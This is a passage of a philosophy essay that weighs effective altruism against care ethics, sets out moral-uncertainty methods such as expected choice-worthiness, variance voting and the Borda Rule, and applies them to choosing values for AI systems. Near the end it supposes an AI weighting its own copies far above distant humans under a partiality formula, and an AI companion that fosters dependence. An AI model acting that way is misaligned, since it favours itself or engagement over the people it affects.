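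People who only hear about an impartial helper judge that person more harshly. In four studies in *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett and colleagues, 2018), participants expected such a person to be less loyal and a worse friend and spouse. Law and colleagues found in *Biased Benevolence* that helping distant people at the expense of closer ones also made others less cooperative toward the helper. These judgments may be unfair, but a two-level utilitarian has to count the lost cooperation when deciding which habits to recommend.

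### A project with a limited claim

Effective altruists can also answer care ethicists by claiming less, as MacAskill (2019), who helped found the movement, does in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, "tentatively understanding 'the good' in impartial welfarist terms", and using the results to try to improve the world. Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on wellbeing.

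The definition describes a project and includes no duty to join it or to give up any particular amount. MacAskill chose it partly so that people with many different moral views could take part. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% did not want the definition to include an obligation to make sacrifices. Ordinary members are more divided. When 1,843 of them were asked to choose in a 2017 survey, 56.5% called effective altruism a duty or obligation and 37.7% called it an opportunity. Singer's account, which MacAskill quotes among earlier definitions, is also more demanding: "Living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can."

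Under the impartial part of MacAskill's definition, two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be matched one-to-one with people in the other who have the same level of wellbeing. Suppose that in world A a woman's daughter has a wellbeing of 80 and a stranger has 30, and that in world B their levels are swapped and nobody else is affected. The daughter in each world matches the stranger in the other, and everyone else matches themselves, so the two worlds are equally good.

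This condition is about how good worlds are, not about how anyone should act. The mother can agree that A and B are equally good and still believe that she has a special obligation to bring about A. She doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept the condition, since an egalitarian would also say that the swap makes no difference to how good the world is. The condition covers only finite populations, so it avoids the puzzles about infinitely many people.

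Within the project, the mother cannot say that A is the better world because the girl in it is hers. MacAskill excludes partialist views of the good, such as the view that the wellbeing of one's compatriots counts for more. He explains the word "tentatively" only as it applies to welfarism. If members became convinced that the best way to do good might involve promoting something other than wellbeing, he would change the definition to speak of "doing good" instead of "benefiting others". He does not say what would lead him to give up impartiality.

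Chappell sets a similar limit when he discusses Mrs. Jellyby, who neglects her children for charitable work in Africa in Dickens's *Bleak House*. He argues that her fault is bad parenting, which does not count against impartial philanthropy, and that feeling terrible about the neglect would not excuse her. In his view, impartial beneficence applies once people have met their prior duties, so someone who believes in special obligations can tell Mrs. Jellyby to look after her children first and then do as much good as she can with whatever she has left for charity.

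Much then depends on how many duties come before beneficence. Chappell doubts that people owe special care to their neighbours or fellow citizens, but he says that if they do, they have one more obligation to meet before beneficence begins. Noddings thinks that when a stranger addresses us directly, we must respond. If that is a special obligation, a city dweller who passes several people asking for help each day may have little left over for impartial giving. Noddings and Chappell could therefore agree on his principle and still disagree about most donations. A utilitarian, who does not believe in basic special obligations, can't object to Mrs. Jellyby on the grounds Chappell offers here and has to appeal to the impartial benefits of good parenting instead.

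### The critics of 2023

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, edited by Adams, Crary and Gruen, deals mainly with effective altruists' work on animals. The editors complain that funders will pay for sanctuaries to care for individual rescued animals only if this care produces further results, such as visitors who go on to support more effective animal charities. In their view, that turns care and empathy into "mere means to other ends".

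Neither Singer nor MacAskill appears to have published a direct reply to the volume, but Chappell wrote a scathing review of it. He said that funders look for further results because a sanctuary directly helps very few animals for its cost. One contributor had asked whether it was acceptable to ignore the suffering of animals one could save now in order to save more by indirect means. Chappell pointed out that anyone who rejects the indirect means ignores the suffering of even more animals. The miners case involves the same kind of trade-off, and he complained that the contributors hardly acknowledged that such trade-offs exist.

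MacAskill's definition can accommodate part of the sanctuaries' case. One contributor defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, a collection of reviews of the volume, Wyatt Radzin argues that effective altruism's utilitarian core rules out owing anything to a particular animal. Utilitarianism does rule this out, at least at the basic level, but MacAskill's project allows Esther's companions to have a special obligation to her. It is harder to see why a donor who has never met Esther would have one. The editors could also say that care is valuable in itself, beyond any benefit to the animals. This would challenge welfarism, which MacAskill says he is willing to revise, but they would still have to explain how much suffering is worth leaving unrelieved for the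 sake of care.

MacAskill had written that effective altruists were unlikely to focus on rectifying an injustice if they could do more good by leaving it in place. Gruen took this to show that they cannot acknowledge injustice as bad. Chappell replied that it shows only that they don't give injustice absolute priority, and he is right about the logic. But Gruen could make a better objection. If only wellbeing makes outcomes better or worse, an injustice makes the world worse only through its effects on people's wellbeing or on how wellbeing is distributed. The definition therefore leaves out any further way in which being wronged might be bad.

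Chappell was less careful with another contributor, the philosopher Matthew Halteman. To illustrate his charge that the volume was full of moralizing without argument, he quoted Halteman as saying that a large investment was "morally ill-advised". Halteman protested that his sentence had begun "One might object that", and that he had discussed the case on the other side immediately before it. Chappell apologized and withdrew the criticism, then deleted the passage when Halteman pointed out that the misattribution was still there. Another reader thought the mistake understandable, because Halteman goes on to support the objection at some length. The episode is a reason to be wary of Chappell's sweeping verdict on the other contributors, though it does not affect his argument about trade-offs.

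As Dan Boscov-Ellen explains in his review for Oxford Public Philosophy, Crary objects to the idea that people reason best about morality from a detached, universal standpoint, which is a deeper criticism than any complaint about funding. She thinks effective altruists could not make room for their critics' ideas without abandoning their current approach. MacAskill's narrower claim doesn't answer this objection, because effective altruism still compares outcomes from that standpoint. Effective altruists can still learn things that would help them do the most good from people who are closer to a problem. For example, Chappell praised a chapter on India, which reports that animal charities steer shoppers toward cage-free eggs from factory farms when eggs from hens that roam freely are still available.

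Adams discusses Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Singer told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Adams thinks he was obviously right to pay and should have said so. The spending looks like a lapse on Singer's own, more demanding view, but not under MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which covers only the resources a person devotes to doing good.

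Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, is more sympathetic to Singer's doubts. A British nursing home costs about £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years, and effective altruists estimate that this sum would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Pettigrew thinks Singer may have been permitted to pay for the care, but also thinks such figures would make anyone hesitate.

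Pettigrew also argues that people don't have to be strictly impartial to give a lot away. Suppose some money would bring a donor's family 1 unit of wellbeing, or bring strangers 500. She could count her family's wellbeing a hundred times as heavily and still have reason to give the money to the strangers. Pettigrew says he would think no less of his relationship with his family if he knew they would save fifty lives rather than help him, provided they rarely faced that choice. But rich people now face it all the time. He allows that this may be a problem for utilitarianism, but he does not think it helps care ethics, because wealthy people who care almost only for their own circle are mostly caring for other wealthy people, and so perpetuate inequality.

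## Moral uncertainty and the values given to AI systems

A parent who has heard both sides may not know which to believe, and she still has to decide what to do with her money this month. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose a way for her to decide without settling the dispute first. She gives each moral theory a credence, which is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. She then asks how choice-worthy each option is on each theory, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that theory were true, and takes an average:

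Expected choice-worthiness of an option = (credence in theory 1 × choice-worthiness on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × choice-worthiness on theory 2) + …

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness means choosing the option with the highest total.

They defend the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where averaging of this kind is standard. Even if fundamental moral truths are necessary, it can make sense to assign them probabilities, as it does with truths of arithmetic. Someone who has never worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. People also can't always tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person may be unsure what chickens experience or what makes anything a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she knew how careful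 to be.

### Extra weight for family

The book's eighth chapter applies this reasoning to partiality. Someone who is confident that everyone's wellbeing matters equally should still have some credence that her family and friends matter more, and almost none that strangers matter more. So she should give family and friends some extra weight, though less than a convinced partialist would. If she can give the same benefit to a friend or to a stranger, she should choose the friend. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) believed that nobody had drawn this conclusion before.

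Unlike the two-level view, the appeal to moral uncertainty concedes to care ethicists that relationships might give reasons in their own right. The extra weight a parent gives her child therefore doesn't vanish whenever she could do slightly more good elsewhere, but its size depends on how likely she thinks it is that relationships give such reasons. On this account, a father who comes across a good new argument for utilitarianism ought to favour his daughter slightly less afterwards.

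The same method also supports giving money away. By the book's figures, giving about $3,200 to a malaria charity does as much good as saving a young child's life. MacAskill and colleagues suggest, from a calculation they call very rough, that anyone with at least 0.1 credence in Singer's view of our duties to the poor should give that sum, and that anyone with less than 0.01 credence may keep it. A person could therefore have reason to favour her family over strangers when the benefits are equal, and still have reason to give away money she would have liked to spend on her family.

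### How the exchange rate decides the case

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on comparing the theories. A mother thinks there is a 0.7 probability that impartiality is correct and a 0.3 probability that a view counting her child five times as much as a stranger is correct. She can save either her child or two strangers.

| What the theories agree on | Save the child | Save two strangers |
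|---|---|---|
| A stranger counts 1 on both | (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) = 2.2 | (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 2) = 2 |
| The child counts 1 on both | (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) = 1 | (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 1.52 |

In the first row the mother should save her child, and in the second she should save the strangers. Her credences are the same in both rows, and the partial view still counts the child as five strangers. The rows differ only in the exchange rate, which is how much a unit on one theory is worth on the other. She should save her child if her credence in the partial view is above 0.25 at the first rate, or above 0.625 at the second.

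MacAskill and colleagues think a person could sensibly believe either of two utilitarian theories that rank every option identically. They imagine Sophie, who used to give her family and friends extra weight and now thinks everyone counts equally. She might have decided that relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought. They call this Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might have decided that she should "be a brother to all", so strangers matter as much as her family always did. They call this kinship utilitarianism, and much more is at stake under it. They suggest that disappointment would be a fitting response to the first discovery, and a sense of wonder to the second.

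Chappell's advice to level up sounds like kinship utilitarianism. If so, it is less comforting to a partial parent than it first appears, because it leads to the second row. If she divides her 0.7 credence between the two versions, anything above 0.05 in the kinship version is enough to favor the strangers. MacAskill finds it plausible "to some extent" that the higher-stakes version will usually decide the matter, but he worries about fanaticism when someone has only a very small credence in it.

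If Sophie changed her mind because impartiality is simpler, they think she should give more weight to the Benthamite version. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is that these particular people are her family, they think she should give more weight to the kinship version. This is sensible advice, but following it means returning to the moral argument she had hoped to avoid.

Some philosophers think it is hopeless to weigh one moral theory's concerns against another's. Edward Gracely, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, called the attempt "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and concluded that people should act on whichever theory is most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly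 wrong on both. They think she should take the third, although she is certain that it is wrong and could not arrive at it by following a single theory.

For theories that really cannot be compared, they recommend variance voting. This method rescales each theory's values for the options to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which gives equally credible theories equal influence. In the constructed example, the impartial theory values the child at 1 and the strangers at 2, rescaled to −1 and +1. The partial theory values them at 5 and 2, rescaled to +1 and −1. With credences of 0.7 in the impartial theory and 0.3 in the partial one, the child scores (0.7 × −1) + (0.3 × 1) = −0.4 and the strangers score 0.4, so the mother should save the strangers.

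When two theories disagree about two options, however, the method always favors the more credible theory. The mother would get the same answer if the partial view gave her child the weight of fifty strangers, and Gracely's rule would also have given her that answer. MacAskill and colleagues could reply that the method isn't meant for her, since they think theories like Sophie's can be compared.

The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the mother's credence in the partial view is 0.48. Variance voting favours the strangers if her only options are to save the child or to save the strangers, but it favours the child if she could also save nobody, which is worth 0 on both theories. This happens because MacAskill and colleagues tentatively apply the method only to the options a person actually has. They admit they are not sure how serious the problem is, but point out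 that nobody could apply the method to every conceivable option.

### Whether care ethics fits the method

The example so far has used a partial view that includes a number for how much better one choice is than another, but few care ethicists would supply one. Held thinks the father who teaches troubled children can be right to go home, but she does not say how much better going home is than staying.

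The book allows for theories that only rank options, and gives Kant's as a plausible example. It handles these theories with the Borda Rule, from voting theory. On each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by her credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option. In the book's example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but knows that a mob will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial, or acquit him.

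| Julia's credence | Her ranking on that theory |
|---|---|
| 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 0.34 in common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 0.31 in a duty-based theory | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. Under Gracely's rule, the judge would instead convict an innocent man because of a theory she thinks is probably false. If a care ethicist can rank a father's options, the scoring method could count her ranking too.

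But someone who shares Held's view of trust may find no common measure for a child's trust and the welfare of other children, so she might say that some of his options can't be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues think that occasional gaps like this do little harm. On their view, one option is still better than another if it has higher expected choice-worthiness under every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons.

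Widespread gaps in comparability are more troublesome. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a theory on which benefits to different people can never be compared. She can save a hundred lives or cure one other person's headache. Since the second theory leaves the comparison open, one way of filling it in makes the headache a trillion times as important, and even her tiny credence in that theory then prevents a verdict. The proposed remedy is to rescale each filled-in version by its variance before combining it with utilitarianism. Saving the hundred lives then wins easily.

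A care ethicist could object that this method assigns numbers where she said there were none. Defenders of the method would answer that the numbers are only a device for reaching a decision, not a description of her theory. That seems fair, because someone who has to act will favour one option anyway, and it is better to use a method than to favour one by accident.

Her more basic objection would be to the weighing itself. In a case like that of Carse's crouching child, there may be no ranking to enter into the calculation until someone has attended to the child. The book has little room for this objection because it treats the rules for deciding under uncertainty as rules of rationality, and its account explicitly does not respond to uncertainty about what is rational. Someone with 0.3 credence in care ethics can therefore give weight to its verdict on a case, but not to its doubts about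 weighing verdicts. The book is right that hedging has to stop somewhere, but a care ethicist has no particular reason to agree that it should stop at the rules of rationality. The method accommodates partiality well, since partiality can be a matter of extra weight, but it handles the rest of care ethics poorly.

### Choosing values for an AI system

Companies that build AI systems face the same moral uncertainty on behalf of everyone who uses them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on giving AI systems human values, reports that combining ethical theories has become popular because no single theory seems to suit every case, and that the moral side of the problem is often missing from technical work.

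A developer could combine moral theories by maximizing expected choice-worthiness, but would have to choose an exchange rate between them. If the mother in the constructed example gets the rate wrong, she makes one bad choice. A developer who gets it wrong could repeat the mistake in every conversation a system has, and few users would know that anyone had chosen a rate. This is an inference from the example. Much of what follows about partiality in AI systems is also inference, because the arguments it draws on were about people.

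An AI system can be impartial in its own choices and still help a user to be partial. Suppose a mother asks an assistant to improve her daughter's scholarship application. The mother is favouring her daughter, but the assistant is not if it would do the same for any other parent. If the foundation that awards the scholarship used the same assistant to rank applicants, it would be wrong for the assistant to raise the daughter's score because it had worked with her mother. Care ethicists, who accept impartiality in hiring committees, could agree with this, and also that the assistant should not help a manager rig a job interview for his nephew.

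Helping every parent equally well won't always be good for the children. Ruth and Omar, in Parfit's dilemma, could not communicate, and both children ended up worse off. Their assistants might be able to, and could propose that each parent help the other's child instead. A utilitarian would want assistants to look for such bargains, and even a very partial parent should welcome them if she can trust the other side to keep its word.

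The book's argument for giving one's family extra weight does not carry over easily to the system's own choices. It works for a private person because hardly any plausible view requires her to prefer a stranger to her friend when the benefits are equal. One could argue similarly that an assistant should give its own user a little extra weight, in case it has a special obligation to her. But an assistant that divides something scarce among many people is in much the same position as an official, and on many plausible views an official who favours a friend does wrong. The assistant therefore risks acting wrongly whether or not it favours its user.

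### Which human reasons carry over

Assigned responsibility is the reason for partiality that transfers best to AI, because Goodin's account of parents' duties does not require love. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, draws on business ethics and law to reach a similar conclusion. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers are in this position because they control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and how it keeps people engaged. On this view, they owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, even if a breach would do no harm.

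Under this proposal, the company, not the machine, has the special obligation. The obligation is also firmer than Goodin's, which depends on the good that assigning duties does. A company that designed an AI companion to keep lonely people using it longer than they wanted would presumably be disloyal to them even if they came to no harm. This loyalty limits what a developer may do to its users, but it does not imply that their interests count for more than other people's when an assistant could hurt someone else.

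The argument from emotional need applies poorly to AI systems. Singer's defence of parental love relied on what happened when the kibbutzim tried to suppress it, but a developer who trains a system to treat users equally has no such attachment to overcome, unless earlier training created one. Users do form attachments, though, and an impartial calculation has to include what they would suffer if an AI companion suddenly stopped responding warmly. Hare's reason for relying on habits may apply in part. AI systems can work through an argument much faster than people can, but they may have very little information about the user, and fixed habits would protect users from clever calculations based on bad information.

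*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) argues that external rules and human feedback cannot produce a moral AI, and that a system needs a sense of self and enough empathy to care about others' interests as its own. If this worked, it might raise Chappell's problem for Slote again. A system that felt most strongly for its user could neglect everyone else its actions affected, and its designers would have to decide whether that was a bias to correct.

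Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes an openly partial formula for AI systems. An agent multiplies each individual's wellbeing, *w*, by *c*, the degree to which that individual is connected to the agent's own pattern of information, then adds up the results. If *c* were the same for everybody, the result would be impartial. Hendrycks instead proposes giving humans and AI systems deep shared histories, so that human flourishing becomes part of an AI's rational self-interest.

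A system might then protect people without being forced to, which is the formula's appeal. The danger is that the formula also covers the system's copies. If a copy had a connection of 0.9 and a villager who had never used a computer had one of 0.1, a benefit to the copy would count nine times as much as an equal benefit to the villager. These numbers are invented, but any version of the formula has to settle how much weight to give people with whom the system shares little history. Godwin's question about the word "my" seems harder to dismiss when a machine uses the word.

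### The care-ethical answer

Care ethicists could reply that all these proposals are wrong to start with weights. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related objection to the usual training method, in which people judge which of two answers is better and developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. It argues that this method cannot represent relational ethics at all, because "relational obligations are not preferences". Its alternative framework, Relate, takes the relationship between a person and an AI system as the basic unit, rather than a pair of answers or a written principle.

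The premise is right, since a mother's duty to her daughter doesn't depend on how strangers rate her conduct, but the conclusion is too strong. People's judgments can be evidence of obligations without constituting them, and a model trained on those judgments might learn to act as a good friend would. Care ethicists are most concerned with a harder question, which is whether the model would depart from the usual pattern at the right times for a particular person.

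*CounterMoral* (2026), a test of methods for editing the moral judgments of language models, includes care-ethics items that illustrate the worry. In one, researchers try to change a model's description of "creating a special date list" from thoughtfulness to redundancy. The item leaves out who made the list, who it was for, and whether that person wanted to be reminded. Carse would say that we cannot tell whether the act was caring without knowing these things.

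*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that human values are ready-made for developers to collect. It argues that things come to matter to people through practices of care, so a system that takes over those practices may change the values. It discusses the writer Brian Christian's suggestion that powerful AI could become a bad caregiver, one that spoils people until they can do little for themselves. Held gave a similar warning about human carers, whose benevolence can turn into control. An assistant that wrote the daughter's whole application might win her the scholarship but leave her less able to write the next one. Utilitarians can count that as a harm if they notice it, but a carer who knew the girl would be more likely to notice.

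But the paper uses "care" more broadly than Held does, to mean any way in which something comes to matter to someone. It grants that drug cartels care about their operation just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own, and concludes that caring responsibly means also caring about the ethics of what one cares about. An effective altruist will ask what standard distinguishes the two organisations, and will suggest their effects on everyone's wellbeing. Held could answer that care in her sense is already a value as well as a practice, and that a cartel fails by that value because of how it treats people. A developer who preferred her answer would still have to decide how far a system's care should extend beyond the person it is talking to.
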